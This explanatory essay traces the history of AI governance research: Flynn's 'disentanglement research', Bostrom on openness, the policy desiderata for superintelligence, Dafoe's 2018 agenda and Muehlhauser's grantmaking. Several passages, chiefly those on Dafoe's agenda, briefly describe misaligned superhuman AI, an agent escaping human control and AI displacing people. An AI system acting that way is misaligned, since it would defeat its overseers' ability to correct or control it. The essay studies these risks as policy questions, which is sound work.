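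People now get in through a formal application process rather than by emailing the right person. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, applicants fill in a written form and take a reasoning test of about 20 minutes. The most promising then do a paid trial task, followed by an interview and reference checks. GovAI has no strict degree requirements. It pays each fellow £12,000, contributes to travel costs and can sponsor a visa. Fellows spend their first two weeks exploring the field and then choose a research project with a supervisor's help. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes a version for people who want to do something other than traditional research. In summer 2026 its projects included some from the UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Martin School.

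## Why did early researchers try to clarify questions before advising on policy?

In 2016 the people who worried about advanced AI had no agreed list of problems to work on. In a conversation with Anderljung, Garfinkel recalled that researchers began by asking "What is going on here?" They also had to ask "What are we trying to do?" The first question is about the technology and its makers, including what advanced AI will look like, how quickly it will arrive and what might go wrong. The second is about aims, because researchers need to be able to describe a good outcome before they can tell which policies lead to it.

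Garfinkel thought that much of the early research was probably naive, since people came from other subjects and knew little about AI. But he thought it made sense to start with such broad questions, because people understood advanced AI about as well as someone in the 1500s could have understood the internet. If that person had learned that people would one day send messages much faster and find information much more easily, they might have guessed that businesses would grow larger, but they would have pictured very fast carrier pigeons. Rules based on that picture would have been of little use. Garfinkel therefore thought that people should work out which problems mattered before putting many resources into any one of them.

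### Flynn's case for waiting

Carrick Flynn, who recruited staff for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, argued for this attitude in September 2017. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017), he coined the term "disentanglement research" for work that clarifies concepts and questions in an area where people have not yet agreed on them. He thought AI strategy needed this work more than anything else, and that most policy work should wait for it.

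Flynn's first premise was that the big questions depended on one another. Strategists needed to know whether one AI project or many would dominate, how rivals could come to trust each other, and how openly laboratories should publish. For example, how much a laboratory should publish depends partly on how close its rivals are, and publishing brings those rivals closer.

Few people could sort out such questions. Flynn had tried and failed, and he had watched people he considered much more capable struggle too. He came to see the skill as a separate aptitude, like a gift for languages or mathematics. He could recognise good work of this kind when he read it, but recruitment was very hard because the only good sign that someone could do it was that they had done it before.

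A mistaken policy might be hard to undo. People who lobby for a law can rarely get a government to pass its exact opposite soon afterwards, and "it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it". Flynn did not know whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up national AI laboratories, or make developers strictly liable for accidents.

Researchers couldn't rely on ordinary rules of thumb either. Flynn had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, competition and government regulation might be harmful, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might help. Nobody held these positions firmly, and Flynn found them very counter-intuitive. But strategists who couldn't rule them out could easily push policy in the wrong direction.

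While they waited, Flynn advised most of his readers to build careers in influential places, especially the US federal government, because the field might one day need to mobilise them quickly. Three months earlier, 80,000 Hours had published an interview, Wiblin (2017), *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, and a guide to careers in the area. Flynn now gave people who wanted to start at once the discouraging news that most of them, including extremely talented ones, would find it difficult to contribute directly in the near term.

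Some people who reviewed Flynn's draft doubted that disentanglement was as central as he claimed. They disagreed about how many concrete, well-defined questions were already available and how much the answers would help. If there were plenty, ordinary economists and lawyers could start on them without waiting for a rare kind of thinker. Jade Leung also pointed out that Flynn had discussed researching strategy and carrying out policies, but not researching which policies would put a strategy into effect. This omission weakens his conclusion, because his point about irreversibility applies much more to laws and campaigns than to studying the options.

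### The few recommendations that seemed safe

Flynn thought that strategists could already make three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to Bostrom's common good principle, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, to fund joint research projects in relatively neutral countries, with open membership and a strong commitment to the same principle.

Miles Brundage worried that the fourth item on Flynn's list, a large new project, might create new ways for information to leak and might politicise AI more than was wise. Governments could instead give money and computing hardware to existing developers that agreed to inspections, though this too had disadvantages. Brundage thought detailed proposals were unlikely to be robust at that stage because strategists' knowledge had so many gaps. Arms races were "probably bad", but there were many imaginable ways to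 avoid one and nobody knew which was best, so even the safest advice on Flynn's list left a government with most of the decision still to make.

As an example of research that might help, Garfinkel wanted a map of the ways AI could develop. Capabilities might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or a sudden breakthrough might take AI from roughly its present level to outperforming humans at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought the real transition would probably not look much like either. A good map would let researchers say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C, or that governments should try to steer towards A.

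In 2017 nobody had such a map. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Eric Drexler of FHI had different visions of the future of AI and found it difficult to explain them precisely to one another. Important terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were still vague. Researchers could also respond to this uncertainty without first resolving it. In a talk the same year, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI recommended putting some resources into strategies for each of several scenarios.

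### Should AI developers share their work?

Bostrom's paper on openness shows what disentangling could achieve. OpenAI's launch had started an argument about how much AI developers should share. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people disagreed about this both inside and outside the AI safety community. Many feared that a few people would control the most powerful AI. Elon Musk proposed giving AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have an overwhelming advantage.

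Bostrom began by distinguishing the things a developer can share: its code, scientific findings, data, safety methods, goals, and information about what its systems can do. Sharing each of these has different effects. He then separated two long-term problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good.

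He concluded that openness about safety and goals would probably help with both problems. His worry about close races applied to open science and code. If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. Suppose the leading team needs six months to build and test safety controls after the AI itself works. It can take that time and stay ahead if it leads by a year, but not if it leads by a month. A team with a small lead would also fall behind if its safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. When there are more competitors, it is more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for them all to agree to hold back.

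Openness has the political advantage of making it harder for one group to monopolise the benefits of AI. But Bostrom thought it also makes a "singleton" less likely, meaning a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which might represent everyone or only a few. He thought a singleton could be useful if technology makes destruction much easier than defence. For example, if many independent groups could engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, somebody would probably release it eventually, by accident or on purpose.

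Openness might not spread power more widely. When algorithms are shared openly, computing power matters more, which favours governments and rich companies. But if only one insight is missing, open access to everything else favours small groups. When each team must discover everything for itself, a team twice as large has more than twice the chance of winning, whereas with shared knowledge its chance might only double. Bostrom could not tell which effect would be larger, because nobody knew whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck.

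Bostrom doubted that many AIs of similar strength would keep each other in check, as some people hoped. Competition among modern humans, he pointed out, had done little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Systems built from the same public code might also share a flaw. He took more seriously the idea that outsiders could improve safety. Developers get frequent feedback on what their system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety.

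| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, provided that it does not reveal too much else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, risky close to advanced AI |

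A laboratory might start open and close later to gain the benefits of both openness and secrecy. Anything it published early would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and many people favoured openness because of that promise.

Values also affect the answer. Almost 1% of people die each year, so if superintelligence would extend lives, someone who cares mainly about people alive now has a strong reason to want it sooner. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care more about avoiding extinction, even if that delays superintelligence.

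The argument about races holds only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety. A large lead for a reckless or malicious developer would be worse than a close contest. Still, Bostrom had replaced a vague dispute about whether openness was good with several narrower questions that people could investigate. In 2017, as Chatham House later noted, open approaches still seemed to be gaining influence. By 2026 much of the debate concerned open weights, the freely downloadable numbers that make up a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats openness as a matter of degree, as Bostrom did, and proposes several tiers of release for such models, with the tier chosen on the basis of a rigorous risk assessment.

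### What should a policy for superintelligence achieve?

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote a first version of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* in 2016, revised it in 2018 and published it as a book chapter in 2020. To work out what policy should aim for, they assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence might arrive this century and asked which properties of a policy would matter more than usual if it did.

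People already disagree about politics, so the paper does not defend one ideal society. It describes how the prospect of superintelligence should shift a person's views from wherever they start. Let X be the weight that someone gives to a goal today, such as economic equality, and let Y stand for the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence. The paper looks for a function f that turns the first weight into the weight that the same person should give to the goal in those circumstances:

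new weight = f<sub>Y</sub>(X)

The simplest f adds a fixed amount to everyone's X, so socialists and libertarians should both care more about equality than they do now, though they would still disagree about how much. The paper uses the term "vector field" as a metaphor. In mathematics, it means a map that assigns an arrow to every point. The method only works if the arrows for most starting points have something in common, because if each ideology needed its own answer, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table".

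The paper's main claim is that several such common shifts exist, including one that concerns risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger of superintelligence without having agreed to it. Anyone who cares about fairness should therefore want her to share the benefits too, and more strongly than they would if the technology endangered only its users.

Another shift comes from extreme wealth. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how large the world economy would have to be for 5% of its output to give everyone $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, that income would cost about $300 trillion a year, so the economy would have to produce about $6 quadrillion a year. That is 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, depending on how one compares prices between countries, or roughly six doublings. Output per person had doubled about every 35 years over the previous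 century, so six doublings at that rate would take about 210 years. Hanson had argued that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence.

In such a world, even slight generosity would achieve a lot. Whether a super-rich state gives away 0.1% or 10% of its income might matter much less than whether it gives anything at all. The paper calls this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It recommends making sure that generosity never falls to zero, rather than trying to raise its average level, as one might today.

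If a society gave digital minds one vote each, a person or a digital mind could win elections by making copies. The society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let voting power go to whoever could pay for the most copies. An AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would undermine consent, because agreeing to a deal would no longer show that the deal was acceptable. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that such consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser.

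The goals on the list can conflict. One is to prevent wealth and power from becoming needlessly concentrated. Another is for someone to be able to stabilise the world if a failure of coordination threatens catastrophe, which the paper suggests might mean preferring a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage. The paper does not rank the goals. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary, stresses that the work is "not a policy proposal", and a minister could not have drafted a law from it. The goals were useful as tests for later proposals, such as whether a plan compensates the people it puts at risk.

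### Replies to Flynn

Several readers who liked Flynn's essay questioned his advice to wait. One, who said they had an inside view of policymaking, warned that governments would not wait. China had released a national AI strategy a few months earlier. Officials in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo but had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks that month on the strategic importance of AI. If AI strategists kept quiet, people who cared less about rigour would advise governments instead and gain the influence that comes from advising early. An early adviser could also present AI to politicians as a safety issue before someone else presented it as a source of military advantage.

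This reply exposes a gap in Flynn's argument. He had treated early policy as something careful people could prevent by holding back, but his point about irreversibility also applies to bad policies that others adopt in the meantime. However, the reply depends on the strategists' advice being better than what governments would otherwise hear. Flynn doubted this because he did not know which direction to recommend.

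Another reader compared AI strategy with medicine. If ten clever effective altruists tried to deduce how the medical establishment works, the reader wrote, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. The reader thought AI strategy depends on governments and companies that are just as complicated, so researchers might learn more by working in them. Flynn would have agreed with part of this, since his essay also asked for specialists in Chinese politics, diplomacy and defence, and urged people to enter government. They disagreed about whether such experience is mainly useful for carrying out a strategy or is needed to devise one.

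A third reader doubted that disentanglement would ever be finished. Nobody can foresee every flaw in a policy, but governments can often correct one, so the reader suggested that the field might do better to "start iterating and create feedback loops". In some areas the chance to act might last only one to five years. Iterating works well for policies whose failures are small and visible, such as a reporting rule that requires the wrong information. It works much less well for arms races and other processes that are hard to reverse, which worried Flynn most.

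Other readers couldn't tell what disentanglement research was. One searched the websites of MIRI and FHI for the term and found nothing, then asked for three examples and a list of open questions. A reply elsewhere in the discussion suggested Bostrom, Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's economics, which are hard models for a beginner to follow. Another reader proposed small teams of outside specialists, such as a historian, a game theorist and a deep learning expert. Agreement between separate teams would be evidence for a conclusion, a check that a single close-knit group in Oxford could not provide.

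Flynn's essay is now labeled "No longer endorsed", with no explanation of which parts he gave up or why. The essay also advertised jobs at FHI in September 2017, so it would have gone out of date anyway. The label is therefore weak evidence against the argument for waiting. The later experience of people who tried to find clear goals is more informative.

### From finding answers to training people

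In a September 2020 essay on the field's theory of impact, Dafoe gave a different reason for doing research before anyone could say what policy should follow. He thought most of its value lay in preparing the people who did it, whereas Flynn had hoped it would reveal the right direction.

Dafoe distinguished two views of research. On the "product model", research is valuable because it yields a written answer to a specific question, as vaccine research yields a vaccine. On the "field-building model", it also trains researchers, gives them authority and contacts, and attracts new talent. He estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written product. He thought the product accounted for a larger share of the value in technical safety research, though still less than half.

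Dafoe's example was international control of AI. He predicted that any detailed plan written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", but that people would still learn a lot from trying to write one. The history of nuclear weapons shows why. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. When governments tried to negotiate that control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that Wells could not have foreseen, including espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the negotiators. Dafoe concluded that the field needed a wide range of experts who could adapt to such details and already had decision-makers' trust.

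He wanted many kinds of experts because he was unsure what form the danger would take. A single superintelligent agent might escape control, an "ecology" of AI systems might gradually displace people, or AI might transform society as steam power and electricity did. The last two possibilities drew attention to structural risk, meaning harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and power rather than from accidents or deliberate misuse. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, which are hard to blame on any one person. A group that studied only the laboratories closest to superintelligence could miss this kind of harm.

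Dafoe's view makes expertise the goal, which partly answers the reader who thought that institutions had to be learned from experience. But it is hard to test, because few outsiders can measure a centre's competence and connections, though anyone can read and judge its papers. The 80% was Dafoe's own guess, and he directed a centre that would benefit if donors believed it. He still thought researchers should aim to write good papers, since the other benefits came largely as by-products of doing so. GovAI produced two major reports and 15 academic publications that year.

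### Few goals looked clearly good

In a 2020 post about Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, Luke Muehlhauser, who led that grantmaking, described a past success he hoped to repeat. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, two foundations paid for research on what would happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill to help the successor states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

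Nunn and Lugar could see the danger and knew that fewer unguarded warheads would be better. Muehlhauser could rarely be as sure which changes would help. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk from AI or shift development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might bring growth that makes politics more cooperative, or leave less time to prepare. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Such uncertainty quickly reduces a goal's expected value. A project with a 60% chance of doing some amount of good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm has only a fifth of the expected value of one certain to do that good.

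The next year, there was still little agreement. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They had "very little consensus" about which goals would help, or even about whether slower progress in AI would make a catastrophe less likely. Agreement might have declined over the previous few years, perhaps because the field had more experienced people and so more opinions. Researchers had gained only a little clarity, and other grantmakers at Open Philanthropy found it more easily in work on pandemics.

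Nearly four years after Flynn's essay, the overall strategic picture he wanted to wait for had not appeared. This shows that waiting for a clear picture was a poor rule for deciding when to act. It does not prove that early policies would have worked, since they too might have done either good or harm. Muehlhauser funded the few goals he thought clearly worthwhile, such as certain kinds of technical safety research, along with training and efforts to clarify strategy. Much of the money went to people who did not share his longtermist views. Like Flynn, he suggested that people build credibility in government and companies to be ready for an "AI crunch time", when the most important decisions would have to be made. He guessed that this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years.

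A reader posting as weeatquince disputed the claim that people had tried hard to find good goals. The reader had asked GovAI and several similar organisations about gaps in research, and heard "time and time again" that nobody was doing policy research of this kind. The reader also thought it was easy to name a useful goal, such as making sure that the people with influence over AI are well equipped to make good decisions. One step towards that would be clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

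Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work without publishing it, and that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree. People disagreed even about weeatquince's goal, though some critics thought it unimportant rather than harmful. But keeping the work private added to the problem, because outsiders could not correct or build on the arguments, and might repeat them without knowing. Garfinkel had similarly noticed that newcomers assumed experienced people had a well-developed account of the problem in some unpublished document, and so picked a narrow topic and left the basic questions alone.

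### Waiting for the technology

Some people who expect powerful AI soon still argue for waiting. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Wiblin in September 2025 that he saw an 80% to 90% chance of general superintelligence within 20 years. Even so, he thought most proposals for regulating advanced AI were premature.

Like Flynn, Ball worried that early rules would be hard to reverse. For example, if a few AI companies became enormously rich and powerful, freely available open-source models might be an important counterweight, and regulation passed too early could cripple them. Ball did not know whether open models would serve that purpose or turn out to be a terrible idea, and he feared that a government acting on a guess could "bring about the world that we do not want". He also argued that a government needs more confidence to impose a prediction on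 millions of people than a private person needs to bet on it.

To end the wait, Flynn looked to rare thinkers who could untangle the questions, whereas Ball wanted to see the technology take shape. It was not yet clear, for example, whether AI systems would learn on the job by working with more information at once or by continually changing their own internal settings, and Ball thought each would need a different kind of regulation. In keeping with this approach, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, partly because the new "reasoning models", which work through a problem before they answer, had impressed him.

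He had a longer list of exceptions than Flynn. He favoured rules that require AI companies to be open about their risks and that protect whistleblowers, because these would help in almost any future. He also supported action against well-understood dangers, such as quantum computers breaking today's encryption. These measures are narrower than a pledge to avoid arms races, but a legislature can enact them.

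The case for waiting now depends largely on how fast AI will change the world. If the decisive change takes days, as Bostrom thought possible, a government that waits for the technology to take shape will react too late. Ball expects the physical economy to slow the change, because companies need decades to replace equipment and build infrastructure. He thinks stories of an overnight takeover leave this out.

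## What did the first research agenda set out to study?

Flynn wrote in his 2017 essay that FHI would soon publish a broad research agenda. Allan Dafoe had finished a first draft that July, and version 1.0 of *AI Governance* came out on 27 August 2018. In 53 pages, Dafoe tried to list the questions about advanced AI and politics whose answers could be pivotal, with references to published work on each. He thanked nearly 40 people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

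The agenda was the first for AI governance as a field of its own, but others had already listed strategic questions. The Future of Life Institute had written a survey of research topics for its grant applicants, drawing on Luke Muehlhauser's list of strategic projects.

### From AI strategy to AI governance

Dafoe still called the whole field "AI strategy" in the 2017 draft, which Flynn quoted in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He divided the field into four research clusters and compared the work to building a new city.

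| Cluster | Subject | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | What AI can do, what it needs and what limits it | The price and strength of steel |
| AI politics | What companies, governments, publics and researchers want, and how they might clash | The rival aims of developers, residents and businesses |
| AI governance (2017), AI ideal governance (2018) | What people would build if they could cooperate | A master plan for the best infrastructure, laws and norms |
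| AI policy (2017 only) | The measures that carry out the plan | The actual policies for building the city |

Dafoe expected most researchers to need the results of the other clusters. In the same way, a planner has to consider both the strength of steel and the landowners, or the towers will fall down or never be built. The analogy is imperfect because AI, unlike steel, might change which residents hold power.

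For about a year, Dafoe used "AI governance" to mean both the whole field and one part of it. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford that January, described an "AI governance problem" with three clusters, one of which was also called "AI governance". He told Wiblin and Harris that his community had historically said "AI strategy", but that "AI governance or AI politics" would also do. In July, Zwetsloot's syllabus on AI and international security (2018) listed the agenda as forthcoming under the title "AI Governance Research Landscape". Dafoe removed the overlap in August by adding "ideal" to the cluster's name.

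The subject stayed the same under the new name. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, lists nearly identical definitions for both names. In the agenda, Dafoe did not explain the change of name, but he had advised students to present their work in terms an existing discipline would recognise, and political scientists already studied governance.

The agenda still discussed treaties and international bodies in its section on races, but it no longer had a separate cluster for working out the actual policies. This change mattered more than the new name. Jade Leung had found a similar gap in Flynn's essay. Dafoe (2019) restored "Policy" as a fourth heading in conference slides and described it as turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions".

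### A laboratory close to a breakthrough

To explain why anyone should work on AI governance, Dafoe imagined that in a year's time a leading laboratory sees profound progress ahead and concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. These might include detecting lies, manipulating social networks, attacking computer systems, analysing satellite images, persuading people, doing science and perhaps doing AI research itself. The laboratory does not know which ability will come first, how several small advances might combine into a large one, or how hard it will be to make the system safe.

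Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. Someone would have to advise the laboratory, governments and the public, keep rivals from racing, and reassure worried groups so that they did not act out of fear. Countries rarely negotiate and ratify a treaty in 6 to 24 months, so most of the thinking would have to happen beforehand.

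The scenario assumes that one laboratory is ahead, knows it, and has time to ask for advice. If several laboratories are about equally advanced and improve a little every few months, there may never be a moment when everyone can see that the decision has to be made. Dafoe allowed for gradual change elsewhere in the agenda, though a gradual scenario sounds less urgent.

He then named four sources of catastrophe:

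- **Robust totalitarianism.** Cheap sensors, lie detection and tailored persuasion could help a government find and break up any opposition. Autonomous weapons would remove an old check on dictators, who have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on citizens.
- **War between great powers.** A country might attack because it fears that a rival's AI will soon give the rival a decisive advantage. Automated systems might also escalate a crisis faster than people could manage. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe added that better analysis of sensor data might reveal the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate after an attack.
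- **Misaligned systems.** People might build broadly superhuman AI whose goals do not fully match human values, causing extinction or another permanent loss. Racing makes this more likely, because safety work takes time and money.
- **Values eroded by competition.** Each company or country repeatedly has to choose between what it cares about and what keeps it competitive. Those that give up their values gain power over those that don't. After enough rounds, nobody has the world they wanted, even without an accident or a war.

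Of the four risks, only misalignment requires that humans lose control of a machine. Dafoe called all four negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and concluded that the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. The claim is strongest for totalitarianism and war, which are already political problems. For misalignment, good institutions can give engineers more time but cannot guarantee that they will succeed. Institutions would be sufficient only if they could also stop everyone from building a system that nobody knew how to make safe.

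In a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe kept war and value erosion but widened the other two. He grouped totalitarianism with inequality and social turbulence, and combined misalignment with the old political problem of controlling armies, corporations and parties, which societies have only partly solved. He expected the two problems to become harder to separate as AI strengthens some of these organisations.

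### How suddenly could AI improve?

Dafoe put this question near the start because the answer affects the value of the rest. If every important ability arrives at once, there is little point in studying which will come first. Progress might be broad and rapid if many tasks depended on a common ability, and deep learning had already produced advances in image recognition, translation, speech and games. AI might also speed up AI research, or investors might suddenly put in much more money.

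Progress could also jump because of an "overhang", a store of one input that developers can't use until they have the others. In a footnote, Dafoe illustrated this with a function of three inputs:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

The level of progress equals the smallest of three inputs: algorithm quality, data and computing power. If computing power is at 1 and the other two are at 0, progress is 0 and the computing power is an overhang. Collecting data raises that input to 1, but progress stays at 0. When a better algorithm then raises algorithm quality to 1, progress jumps to 1.

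The same thing can happen when every input is above zero. If algorithms are at 2, data at 8 and computing power at 10, progress is 2, and doubling the computing power changes nothing. Raising algorithms from 2 to 8 quadruples progress, after which any further gain requires more data as well. Someone who tracked only what AI systems could do would miss the build-up in the other inputs. But the function exaggerates the effect because it allows no substitution. A developer can often make up for a weaker algorithm with more computing power, which makes progress smoother.

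Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris an example of each kind of overhang. For computing power, he imagined that someone discovers how to make a generally intelligent program that runs on a laptop, when the world already has enough computers to run millions of copies. For ideas, he described a DeepMind paper showing that game-playing programs improved greatly if they predicted the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average, which researchers could have noticed earlier. For data, he pointed to the physics textbooks, histories and works of Shakespeare already on the internet, which a machine could use once it was able to understand them.

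He also noted that training a system took between one and 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A developer that had just trained its first generally intelligent system might therefore be able to run 10 million copies of it on the same machines.

Dafoe wanted researchers to measure the inputs and model their effects so that they could see such jumps coming. He cited an estimate by Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing power used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous five years, or grown roughly elevenfold each year. The computing power a dollar bought was doubling only every three to five years, so most of the growth must have come from using more hardware for longer, which depends on how much companies are willing to spend.

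An appendix sets out what makes a good warning sign. If E is an important event, such as the arrival of a transformative ability, and Y is the sign, then Y should almost always appear when E is near and almost never otherwise:

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

Dafoe's own "canary", the game of Go, fails the second condition. He also wanted forecasters to choose questions whose answers were uncertain in the near term. If everyone gives an event a probability below 1%, they learn almost nothing when it doesn't happen.

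In 2018, AI systems were far better than people at some games but could not answer Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. As of late 2026, a single system can converse, write software and prove theorems. The ideas of data overhang and common abilities were both useful for anticipating this breadth, because developers achieved it largely by training language models on the text of the internet. But the abilities arrived over several years rather than all at once, so it was worth asking about their order. It is still unclear whether AI that does AI research will make progress much more sudden.

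### How much would safety cost?

Dafoe borrowed another idea from economics, where a production function relates a process's inputs to its output. A "safety production function" would show how much safety a developer gets from more money, talent, computing power or testing time, or from limiting what a system can do. He placed people's views on how hard it is to make AI safe on a scale. The dollar figures below apply his percentages to a hypothetical system that costs $1 billion to develop.

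| View | Extra cost of safety | For a $1 billion system |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% to 10% | $10 million to $100 million |
| Medium | 10% to 100% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Hard or near impossible | More than 100% | More than $1 billion |

Dafoe compared the hardest case to a moon landing with no test launch beforehand. He also included the answer "We don't know".

People who choose "medium" can still disagree about whether developers will pay. Some think companies already have good reasons to, just as bridge builders have good reasons to prevent collapses. Others expect accidents to bring lawsuits and regulation that correct the incentives, which works only if a recoverable accident comes before an unrecoverable one. Some think humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Pessimists expect the pursuit of profit, rivalry and overconfidence to leave too little time.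 A 50% cost might be manageable in some industries but disastrous in others.

Earlier slides for NIPS, a machine learning conference, contain a version of the scale that runs from 10% to 1,000% of development costs. Dafoe, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, also asked whether safety work could proceed alongside development or only at the end. Suppose a system takes 20 months to build and safety adds 50% to the work. If a second team can do the safety work at the same time, it costs money but causes no delay. If it has to wait until the system is finished, it adds 10 months, and a rival nine months behind can overtake.

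In a 2017 talk, whose transcript GovAI later published, Dafoe described a conjecture that aligning an AI system's goals with human values might not be very hard if developers have enough time to test the final system, but might be almost impossible if they don't. If this is right, the engineering problem becomes largely a political one, because governments and companies determine how much time the engineers get.

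The governance problem is harder the more safety lowers performance and the more profit or power a slight performance advantage brings. Dafoe thought it might call for extreme measures if safety greatly lowered performance and the leading developer would gain nearly all the profit or power. He also asked whether engineers could separate a machine's goals from its abilities, so that inspectors could check the goals without learning the developer's technical secrets.

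A reader who posted part of Dafoe's agenda on the forum LessWrong singled out the scale as "a quite good operationalisation" of the difficulty. The scale makes vague disagreements easier to compare, but its percentages were not based on data. Dafoe also let people measure cost in money, time or whatever seemed most appropriate, so two people could both say "30%" and mean very different things.

### Winners, losers and races

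The politics cluster covers voters, the world economy and international security. AI could strengthen a government through surveillance, but Dafoe also considered how it might strengthen citizens. Under American voting rules, for example, people often avoid third-party candidates because they cannot coordinate. A voter might tell a digital assistant to support such a candidate only if 40% of other voters agreed to do the same. Dafoe warned that surveillance tools might arrive before an assistant this capable.

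In economics, he expected AI to favour very large companies, because more customers produce more data, which improves the service and attracts more customers. Countries without a company like Google might spend heavily to create one, a policy he called "AI nationalism". He thought these questions mattered most until AI brought a strategic military advantage, after which security concerns would probably dominate.

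Dafoe defined a technology race as a contest with large gains from being ahead. Competitors in such a race have strong incentives to give up safety, openness or democratic control for a better chance of winning. He found it plausible that a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but asked whether that always holds, citing an economic model in which competitors compete most fiercely when they are far apart.

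A mistaken belief can also start a race. In a conversation with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe discussed Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin made the remark off the cuff while talking to schoolchildren about their science projects, and added that Russia would share its technology, but news media treated it almost as policy. A government that thinks another believes AI is strategic may have to prepare for risky behaviour, even if it does not share that belief.

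What could prevent or end a race? Dafoe described four international bodies, each stronger than the one before:

1. An agency that sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means.
2. A body that also checks compliance and authorises countries to punish violations, like the World Trade Organization.
3. An institution strong enough to enforce the rules itself.
4. An authority that controls the technology directly, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

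He thought a standards agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A body with a monopoly on advanced AI would require great powers to give up a lot of power, and they would want assurance that nobody could turn the body against them.

Dafoe expected cooperation to be more likely when countries have much to gain from it, trust one another, agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly, lose little if another country cheats, and have little reason to cheat themselves. He rated AI worse than other subjects of international agreement on the last four. He was more hopeful about the gains, since countries might come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence. He also thought China and the West had a "relatively cooperative relationship" compared with the rivals in earlier arms races. But the agenda also describes American complaints that China was unfairly extracting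 Western technology, and the trade war they had arguably caused.

In late 2026 companies in the United States and China are competing to build the strongest models, and no international body has the power to restrain them. Some governments have moved further towards competition. In 2025 the American commerce secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, interpreted this as a turn from long-term risk towards speed and global competitiveness. The new name is weak evidence of such a turn, but it is consistent with the incentives that worried Dafoe.

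### When would a state take control?

In 2018 most basic AI research was public, because scientists build their reputations by publishing. Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, as a strategic military technology or even as a strategic economic one. A government might then "securitise" AI, meaning treat it as a matter of national security. It could close some or all research to the public and restrict access to computing hardware.

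All three conditions concern what people believe about AI, so a government could act well before the technology justified it. Dafoe's example was Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch mattered little. But within months, public alarm had helped reorient American technology policy and create the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe wrote that AlphaGo was the closest thing to such a moment for AI, though mainly in countries that prize Go, such as China, Japan and South Korea.

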